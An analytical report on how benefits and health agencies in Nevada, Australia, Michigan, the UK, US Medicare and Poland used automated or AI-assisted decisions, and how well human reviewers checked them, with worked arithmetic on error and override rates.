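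Beyond summaries, VBA has considered having AI propose disability ratings for staff to approve. A VA inventory of AI projects listed a tool for this, Smart Ratings Recommendation, but a spokesperson told The War Horse that the VA had paused it indefinitely. Nevada went ahead with a comparable use of AI in unemployment appeals.

### Nevada's drafted appeal rulings

A Nevadan who disagrees with a decision on unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence from both sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. The state's employment department still had more than 10,000 unresolved appeals in the summer of 2024, including 1,500 left over from the pandemic, according to an opinion article in The Nevada Independent. It had started working with Google on the backlog in September 2023 and signed a contract in August 2024.

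The tool uses generative AI, which composes new text, through Google's Vertex AI Studio. The department holds hearings by video and transcribes them. The software compares the transcript and documents with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then produces a recommended decision to approve, deny or modify the claim, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). A referee then checks the findings and the law behind them, and no ruling takes effect until a person signs it.

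*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a legal commentary, said a ruling was expected to take five minutes instead of three hours. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that the five-minute figure applied only in some cases. That figure leaves out most of the human check, which a department spokesperson later said could add 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent. With that time added, a ruling would take 15 to 35 minutes, which is still five to twelve times faster than before.

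*Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* (Okemwa) quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who told Gizmodo that the time saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". Whether Shah is right depends on how referees used to spend the three hours. If they spent most of that time writing, a draft could save much of it and still leave enough for a thorough check, but if they spent most of it reading exhibits and weighing testimony, a 20-minute review must skip some of that work.

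A referee who held the hearing heard the witnesses and may notice that the draft omits a key answer, but any other referee would have to read the transcript to find the omission, much as a VBA rating specialist would have to open the treatment records to find something missing from a summary. A draft can also be more persuasive than a summary because it gives reasons for one outcome.

State senator Skip Daly objected that referees would come to rely on the tool: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Other critics worry that language models sometimes invent facts and that courts may be unable to overturn a ruling that rests on an AI error, according to midian182 in *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide*. If so, the referee's review could be the last good chance to correct the facts.

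Early reports put the expected launch within a few months of the 2024 contract, but the tool was less accurate than the department wanted. Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the department was only rolling it out in March 2026, by which time the project's price had reached $2.6 million. The delay is to the state's credit, since its large backlog gave it strong reason to hurry.

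The contract requires the tool to reach a 90 percent success rate in reviewers' assessments, according to Hoodline's *Nevada Lets Google’s Robot Judge Tackle Jobless Appeals Backlog* (2026). At exactly that rate, referees would need to correct 1,000 of every 10,000 drafts. Reviewers who read each transcript will find more faults than reviewers who only check that the draft makes sense, so a hurried assessment would make the tool look better. Nevada could avoid this by having referees decide a sample of appeals before seeing the drafts, then comparing their decisions with the drafts.

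## Removing the manual check: Robodebt, Michigan unemployment fraud and UK child benefit

Nevada's referees must sign every ruling the software drafts, but benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and the United Kingdom dealt with a shortage of reviewers by removing a manual check. All three compared their own records with tax, wage or travel data to find overpayments, and they stopped having staff test each mismatch against other evidence before acting on it. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan followed fixed rules, and the UK tax authority matched two databases and had staff stop the payments, so none of the systems was an AI agent.

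### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared benefit recipients' declared earnings with employers' reports to the tax office since 1991. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate, because the employer's figure could cover a whole year while the benefit depended on income in each fortnight. A compliance officer therefore examined the file and contacted the recipient, and could require the employer to say what it had paid and when. The department had the resources to investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*.

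Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, removed most of that work. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the official inquiry's 2023 account of the new process. The department told recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period under review. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the system raised a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.

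Suppose a person earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job. They drew benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declared no income. Suppose also, to keep the rules simple, that the full benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Averaging over the whole year gives:

- Assumed income per fortnight: 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000
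- Assumed overpayment per fortnight: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450
- Alleged debt: 13 × 450 = A$5,850

The person owes nothing, but the system bills them A$5,850 and perhaps a A$585 penalty. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked here if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the system would then have put all the wages before the first benefit payment. An officer could have asked the employer for those dates. Uneven earnings were probably common among recipients because, according to Austaxpolicy, Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work.

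After the online system launched in July 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of investigations it used to carry out in a year. It expected to complete 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, nearly 40 times the old number.

The department had already run a pilot, with results the Royal Commission called alarming. They implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because of averaging. Senior managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved, and the remaining staff could do little to correct the scheme. In January 2017 a whistleblower warned that officers were "not allowed to check" the system's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already supplied. The minister's office dismissed the claims as incorrect, but the department saw that it needed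 a manual check, and the Commission took this as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns.

Recipients and whistleblowers brought Robodebt to public attention by going to the media, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. In the first official assessment, in 2017, the ombudsman was fairly favorable and found the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time", Computerworld's *Ombudsman* reported. About 20 percent of the letters led to no debt, which the ombudsman considered consistent with the earlier manual process, according to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*.

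The 20 percent figure is a poor guide to how many debts were wrong because it covers only people who managed to explain the mismatch. Someone who never saw the letter, or could not find payslips from five years earlier, counted as a debtor. The ombudsman also had incomplete information. The Royal Commission later found that the Department of Social Services had concealed critical information and presented the scheme as lawful.

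In September 2019 the solicitor-general advised that averaged tax data alone could not support a conclusion that someone had been overpaid, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A tribunal had already rejected averaging in many individual cases. On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income without other proof, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year.

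By then the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Beach gives these totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) and calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The government refunded the money and cancelled the debts. An initial class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million, including compensation for people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death connected to a Robodebt. The law firm administering the settlement expects to make fixed payments by March 2027 and start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

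The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts and give people a clear way to seek review. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted its recommendations, some only in principle.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

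Michigan had good reason to look harder for overpayments. A state audit found that mistakes and fraud at its unemployment agency cost $260 million while it was swamped with claims during the Great Recession, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). From October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, the agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide fraud cases without staff.

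MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers had reported. When the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If it received no satisfactory answer, it issued a fraud finding and a penalty without requiring anyone at the agency to look at the case first. Failing to reply is weak evidence of an intent to deceive, particularly because MiDAS went back to claims from 2007, and those claimants might have moved or stopped checking for messages from the agency.

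MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, or roughly 2,400 a month, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The local television station FOX 17 helped expose the mistakes with a year of reports on innocent people whom the agency had fined tens of thousands of dollars. Its later article, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), describes a state audit that found the agency needed to better explain why it was accusing people. The agency had stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and that autumn it said employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

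In 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 old findings that the computer had made by itself, and 93 percent proved wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported the same rate and specified that it applied to cases the computer had decided, so the rate does not cover all 53,633 cases.

The agency next began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them, upholding 7,582 and reversing 6,872 (47.5 percent), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The reversal rate was interim, since about half the cases had yet to be reviewed.

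The gap between 93 and 47.5 percent suggests that even limited staff involvement helped, but some of it must come from differences between the cases. If staff had received the same mix as the computer, with 930 unjustified accusations in every 1,000, they would have had to reject 867 of those to bring the share of wrong findings down to 47.5 percent, even if they confirmed all 70 justified ones. That would leave 133 findings per 1,000 accusations, so staff would have needed about 210,000 accusations to reach 28,000 findings. MiDAS flagged only about a quarter of that number. The cases that reached staff were probably stronger from the start, perhaps because more of those claimants had answered the questionnaire.

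Income averaging also caused most of the errors that remained despite staff involvement. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wage information that covered a whole quarter, whereas Robodebt had averaged income over a year. An employee who checked the arithmetic but not the claimant's actual weekly earnings would have confirmed the mistake.

In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it had finished its review of fraud determination cases and was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

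### HMRC's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually stop qualifying, but they do not have to reconfirm their eligibility until the child is 16, so a wrong payment can continue for years. HMRC decided to look for these families in travel records from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry.

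The travel records were a weak basis for stopping anyone's payments. They came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they included people who had booked a flight but never boarded. The UK does not currently collect border-control data on people leaving. The Home Office told HMRC not to rely on the travel data alone to decide where someone lived, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

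HMRC followed that advice in a pilot from March to December 2024. The Home Office identified claimants who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced compliance staff then searched the payroll tax system (PAYE) for signs that the person still had a job in the UK, and removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC opened inquiries into the other 3,656, about 85 a week, and suspended the payments immediately. It found 61 percent of these claimants ineligible, so the pilot stopped payments to about 1,400 families who were entitled to them.

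For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work. When their arrival was delayed, it used temporary staff and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, policy and analytical staff moved the check to the end of the inquiry, after HMRC had stopped the payments. An internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk. *Child Benefit*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2026), says the change was meant "to streamline the process at an operational level". The National Audit Office's account is more useful because it explains why the process needed streamlining.

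Two other changes made matters worse. The search for absences went back five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout began. HMRC also sent an untested 14-page form with 73 questions to anyone who had traveled to a country in the European Economic Area.

New inquiries rose from between 200 and 400 a week in August to 5,240 in the week of October 20, about 60 times the pilot's average. By the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One of them, Sharna Vincent, had booked a family trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. HMRC's letter arrived two years later, so a search of the previous 12 months would have missed the trip.

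HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. The manual step is relevant to legal tests of human involvement, but it did little to protect families when staff stopped payments without checking the families' payroll records.

The Detail and the Guardian reported the errors, and calls from claimants and letters from members of Parliament alerted HMRC by mid-October. HMRC's own monitoring focused on how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved. It had no direct measure of claimants' experience, and total complaints about Child Benefit had not risen.

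The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as of April 2026, counting cases that the payroll check removed at either stage:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Confirmed eligible another way | 34% | 37% |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

Running the payroll check first would have spared 5,327 families a suspension. Another 8,829 eligible families would still have temporarily lost their payments, so the missing check accounts for less than two-fifths of the harm to eligible people. Even excluding the cases the check would have removed, only 49 percent of the rollout's claimants proved ineligible, compared with 61 percent in the pilot. The longer search period may explain some of the difference.

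Neither category in these results is entirely reliable. HMRC later let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have accepted some who did not qualify. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible. The number of claimants it considered ineligible fell from 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July as people challenged its decisions.

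The most recent figures come from a September 2026 letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). In about 23,700 closed cases, 14,400 claimants (61 percent) were eligible and 9,300 were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. Many residents there fly out of the UK but return by land through the Republic of Ireland, so the flight data could not register their return.

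Earlier reports put the share of legitimate claimants at 71 percent, which was too high because HMRC had not yet decided most of the ineligible cases. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December 2025, which matches the 71 percent figure. The number of eligible claimants later settled at about 14,400, so HMRC must have resumed payments to at least 2,500 people whom it then found ineligible.

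HMRC stopped opening inquiries at the end of October and trained its new staff to run a simpler payroll check. By mid-November they had used it to restore 5,327 payments. The simpler check was less rigorous and tended to favor the claimant, but it shows that HMRC had an alternative to dropping the check when experienced staff were unavailable. HMRC also apologized and backdated payments. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

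HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new inquiries a week. It now checks payroll records first, uses travel data that include ferries and trains, and gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. The rest, slightly more than half, were eligible, but families who reply in time now keep their payments while HMRC checks. For them, this matters more than the modest improvement in data matching.

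### The agencies' case for automation

The agencies were right that manual review left many possible overpayments unexamined. Australia's data match had produced 866,857 of them for three financial years, which officers would have needed 43 years to review at 20,000 a year.

However, those officers had chosen the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, according to passages from the Royal Commission's report quoted by barnoldlaw (2023). The Commission thought that the roughly 20,000 files reviewed for each year had probably already yielded most of the money. If so, investigating 40 times as many people would not have recovered nearly 40 times as much, and a growing share of the letters would have gone to people who owed little or nothing.

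HMRC had a stronger case. It estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, and that the first rollout saved about £60 million. The National Audit Office criticized how HMRC ran the exercise but urged it to keep trying new uses of data. The Treasury had agreed in autumn 2024 to fund recruitment for the rollout. HMRC could have kept the number of cases low until it had enough staff to do the payroll check, though the savings would have come later.

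Some of the efficiency in Australia and the UK came from shifting the agency's work to claimants. The ombudsman found that Robodebt's main efficiencies came from making individuals supply information that the department used to request from employers. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that an internal HMRC document argued that stopping the money first would push claimants to get in touch and show that they still qualified. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout, almost one for every suspended claim. When the National Audit Office reported in June 2026, HMRC had not yet calculated the cost of fixing the problems.

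## Clinician sign-off on AI-assisted denials in Medicare

Australia, Michigan and the UK stopped requiring a manual check before they acted against claimants. Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, requires one in a pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to assess doctors' requests to treat patients, and a clinician must review every refusal made on medical grounds. However, the companies employ these clinicians and earn money from refusals but not from approvals.

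The pilot is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose one vendor each for Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031. Vendors may use machine learning, other AI or fixed decision logic, so their systems probably differ. The software is publicly described as assessing requests and approving some of them, with no mention of AI agents.

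### How a request becomes a denial

Prior authorization means a doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay before treating the patient. Private insurers use it widely, but traditional Medicare had limited it to a short list of services. WISeR extends it to 13 more that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS has reason for concern, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700 percent in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

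CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the process. The doctor's office sends the request and medical records to the vendor, either directly or through the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims. The vendor confirms that the pilot covers the patient and the treatment, then compares the records with Medicare's coverage criteria. It normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

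Software alone can approve a request. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires the vendor to have a clinician with relevant expertise review a request and confirm that it fails the criteria before the vendor refuses it on medical grounds. The vendor can also dismiss a request without considering medical need, for example because the patient's Medicare number is missing. The vendor earns nothing from a dismissal, but the patient must wait while the office files a new request.

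After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. To appeal formally, the doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. The doctor can also skip prior authorization, but then the vendor reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays.

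### What a vendor earns from a denial

For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the vendor

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

where B is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, leaving out the patient's share. The discount, d, is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The vendor gets a quarter of what remains, multiplied by a quality factor, q.

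Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $4,000 and d is 5 percent. A vendor that scores at least 85 out of 100 on quality has a q of 100 percent and earns $950 for refusing the procedure. A score from 60 to 84 lowers q to 95 percent, and a score below 60 lowers it to 90 percent. A vendor scoring below 60 therefore still earns $855, and could make up the difference with about 11 percent more refusals.

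The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that these terms reward vendors for denying care. CMS replies in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that several rules discourage wrongful refusals. A vendor is paid only once per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and must cover the cost of every extra review. It loses the payment if it later approves the request or if the claim succeeds on appeal. If a vendor performs poorly, CMS can also withhold payments or end its contract, which would cost the vendor much more than 10 percent.

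These rules make it unprofitable for the vendor to refuse a request wrongly when the doctor is certain to challenge the refusal. But if the doctor gives up, the vendor earns the same for a wrong refusal as for a correct one, unless CMS finds the mistake on its own.

The incentive also differs from the one in Philadelphia, where hurried approvals helped managers meet a completion target. A vendor that gains $950 from each refusal could afford to give a clinician an hour with the file, but it loses the $950 if the clinician concludes that the patient qualifies. How strongly clinicians feel pressure to refuse depends on how the vendor pays and assesses them.

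CMS told vendors to exempt doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90 percent approved. The first exemptions are due in July 2026. Exemptions give reviewing clinicians fewer files to read without shortening each review. They also give vendors another reason to refuse requests, because vendors cannot earn anything from an exempt doctor's requests, and each wrongful refusal makes an exemption less likely.

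### What CMS measures

CMS says it will regularly audit vendors to check that their decisions follow Medicare's criteria. Accuracy and timeliness both count toward the quality score. The details are in a separate data reporting guide, which EFF obtained through a public records lawsuit. CMS's participant guide and payment summary do not specify how auditors select decisions or how many they examine. They also do not mention measuring how long clinicians spend on a denial or how often clinicians disagree with the software.

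The three-day target cannot replace either measure because it counts all the time between the request and the answer. A vendor can meet it with an hour-long review or with a one-minute review of a file that sat in a queue for two days.

EFF's September 2026 account of the records does not give the time per refusal either, but it reports that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them properly would have taken about 5,000 hours, or about 14 clinicians reading for six hours a day over 60 working days. Fourteen is a modest number for two companies with federal contracts, so the volume of refusals alone would not have forced anyone to sign without reading. The vendors would have needed more clinicians if the reviewers also looked at many requests that they ended up approving.

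### The first months

CMS announced the pilot in June 2025 and launched it about six months later, although doctors and one of the vendors had warned of too little time to prepare. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026. It added more than 800 pages in October, as Cohen and Guariglia reported in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). The records include letters in which CMS questioned four of the six vendors. In the table, the details of those letters come from Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, and the Texas approval rates come from the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

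| Vendor and state | Early results or problems | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Health, Texas | Approved about 62% of requests at first, and 84% after physician review | None reported |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on February 6, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
| Humata Health, Oklahoma | Doctors complained of delays and overlooked records | Says software approves 88% of well-supported requests immediately |
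| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working by its extended deadline of February 5 | Had warned CMS that its software was unfinished |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Refused more requests than it approved in the first three months; sent blank or incomplete letters | No written reply in the October release |
| Zyter, Arizona | Had sent no decision letters, CMS wrote on February 27 | Blamed technical problems and said clinical review was unaffected |

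EFF identifies Virtix as the vendor that had to file a corrective action plan, while Hanson quotes a February letter demanding one from Innovaccer. CMS may have required plans from both. In March, CMS told Virtix that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. The clinician rule allowed this because it lets a vendor that cannot yet review requests properly approve them but not refuse them. Robodebt and MiDAS, by contrast, treated a missing answer as grounds for a debt or a fraud finding. Innovaccer's plan gave up its own income and some of Medicare's savings, but it reduced patients' risk of losing treatment.

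Automatic approval should also have been fast, but in March, Ohio clinics still complained to CMS of long waits. One said it had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, which the regional contractor's computer system generates and the doctor's office has to include on the bill. Patients wait when an approval doesn't reach their doctor, as they would after a refusal.

CMS told members of Congress that vendors decided requests in one to three days, but the members replied in a June 2026 letter that this seemed to leave out the wait for the tracking number (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). The released status reports show that vendors also missed the three-day target for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.

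In an April survey by their trade association, sixteen Washington hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Hospitals dislike prior authorization and may have picked their worst cases, but CMS's own letters support the complaint about delays. Hanson points out that the letters do not show that patients lost necessary care. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that some of the delays came from broken portals and billing mismatches and had little to do with AI.

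### Do the clinicians overrule the software?

In Texas, Cohere approved about 62 of every 100 requests at first and another 22 after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the 38 requests that were not approved at first.

The Medicare Policy Initiative writes only that the physician review followed "initial non-authorization", which is ambiguous. If the software flagged the 38 requests and physicians then did the review that CMS requires before a refusal, they rejected most of the software's negative assessments and were not rubber-stamping. If the vendor had already refused the 38 requests, clinicians must have signed those refusals, and a second review reversed more than half of them. That would be a poor result for the first review, although some doctors may have sent in missing records between the two reviews. The figures also cover only a short period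 in one state.

Approval rates are a weak guide to accuracy. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, often approve more than 90 percent of requests. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center running the pilot, said he had expected some difference from those plans, particularly at the start. WISeR also targets services that CMS already suspected were overused. PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* reports that Medicare's older prior authorization program approved just under 75 percent of 207,000 requests in fiscal year 2023, and that an audit found its reviewers 99 percent accurate. Virtix's approval rate of less than half is harder to explain this way, though Washington's mix of requests may have been unusual.

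Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled details in some refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the vendor still refused the procedure because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he had not heard of any such errors, and vendors say people make the final decisions.

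The clinician's part in these cases matters whether or not AI was involved. If Webb's notes were misread, a clinician either made the mistake or approved it. Both accounts come from doctors whose requests the vendors had refused, and two cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are. But anyone who compared the refusal with the file should have noticed these mistakes.

### Private insurers and the overturn rate

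Patients made similar complaints about private insurers before WISeR, in lawsuits filed in 2023. They alleged that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files, and that UnitedHealth used a prediction tool called nH Predict to stop paying early for care after a hospital stay. Both companies dispute the allegations. Insurers in general have said they do not use AI to deny prior authorization requests.

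Courts are considering how much human involvement counts as sufficient review, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). Several states have also passed laws on the subject. Arizona, for example, requires clinical staff to review each prior authorization denial individually and forbids medical directors from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Critics of insurers often cite appeals as evidence that denials are wrong. In their letter to CMS, the members of Congress cited a federal inspector general's 2018 finding that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 75 percent of the prior authorization denials that were appealed, and wrote that this suggested initial denials were "often unfounded". A 2026 report found a rate of 95 percent for care after a hospital stay.

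A high overturn rate is compatible with almost any error rate among all denials. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients and doctors appeal 40, and the insurer reverses 30. The overturn rate is 75 percent, but the 30 denials found to be wrong are only 3 percent of the total. Nobody has re-examined the other 960, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 3 percent, if all of those were correct, to 99 percent, if all were wrong.

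Appealed denials are also unlikely to be typical. Doctors have more reason to spend time on an appeal when they have a strong case, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate for all denials. But very sick patients and those without help may give up even when the denial was wrong. A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have added a scan or note missing from the original request.

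A high overturn rate is still a good reason to investigate, and it means that more patients should probably appeal. To estimate how many denials are wrong, reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed.

The same arithmetic weakens the payment safeguard in WISeR. If only 30 of 1,000 refusals were reversed, the vendor would lose 30 payments and keep 970, whatever the true error rate. Resubmissions should catch more mistakes than appeals, because the doctor can resubmit without treating the patient first. The members of Congress asked CMS how many refusals doctors appeal, how many are reversed, and what share eventually lead to a paid claim. They also asked when CMS would publish its first audit.

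### The pilot's status in Congress

CMS has evidence that prior authorization can save money without harming patients. An evaluation of its earlier program for routine ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Sutton says WISeR aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". He concedes that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

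In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress, which gave opponents a way to force a vote on repeal. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal. The vote followed party lines, as Olsen reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026).

Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funding (Olsen, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). That bill stalled, and Hanson reports that the temporary spending law Congress passed instead left WISeR running. The temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

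## How often officials overrule the system: Poland's job-seeker profiling and the experiments

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, and clerks could change any result. Poland's labor ministry counted how often they did, a measure missing from CMS's public guidance on the Medicare pilot. In the first six months, clerks changed about six in every thousand results. The ministry treated the low figure as evidence that the tool worked.

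### The questionnaire and the three profiles

The tool applied a fixed scoring formula and involved no AI. It used 24 pieces of information about each person, eight of which the job center already had on file, such as age, sex, education and time out of work. A clerk gathered the other 16 in an interview, matching the person's replies to preset answers. The formula gave each answer up to eight points, with more points for worse prospects. It then weighted the points for "distance from the labor market" and "readiness" to work, and suggested one of three profiles.

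| Profile | Who it was for | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | Mainly job placement, with other help in justified cases | 2% |
| II | People who needed more support and seemed likely to benefit | Placement and counseling, plus training, subsidized jobs or help starting a business if funds allowed | 65% |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | Very little in practice | 33% |

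The shares come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute. People in profile III had no right to most programs, and the special programs meant for them did not exist in every district. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the lack of support helped keep people in this group unemployed. The rules gave unemployed people no way to contest a profile, so the clerk was their main protection against a wrong one.

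Joanna Mazur and co-authors compared the formula with the law behind it and found large differences. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula on pilot data so that about 60 percent of people would land in profile II and 20 percent in each of the other two. It later changed these targets to 70 percent and 15 percent, which it estimated would affect hundreds of thousands of people. The profiles that clerks reviewed therefore depended partly on a budget decision.

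### How rarely clerks changed the result

The override rate was 0.58 percent in the first half-year, according to ministry data reported in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska 2021). Of the clerks, 51.7 percent made no corrections, and in 32 percent of the offices nobody made any. Clerks probably made more corrections later, but the rate stayed below 4 percent, according to *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska 2022).

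Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result in detail, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas. They also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues learned unofficially that the ministry had introduced profiling partly to cope with too few staff and too little money for programs.

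In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 percent of job centers called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. These answers do not mean they thought most individual profiles were wrong. A clerk could agree that someone belonged in profile III and still resent a system that offered the person nothing.

A 2019 survey provides better evidence of what clerks did when they disagreed with the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues questioned one randomly chosen clerk at each of 190 job centers, which were a representative sample. When a result seemed wrong, 18 percent of clerks said they always corrected it, 40 percent usually did, 9 percent did about half the time, 24 percent usually left it alone and 9 percent never changed it.

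If clerks who "usually" corrected results that seemed wrong did so three times in four, and those who "usually left it alone" did so one time in four, the average clerk corrected about 59 percent of such results. An override rate just under 4 percent would then imply that clerks doubted about 7 percent of all results. This estimate is rough, because it relies on clerks' descriptions of their own behavior and ignores differences in how many people each one profiled. But it suggests that overrides were rare both because clerks let some results stand that they thought were wrong and because they doubted few results to begin with. They may have had few doubts because they had not looked closely enough to form a view.

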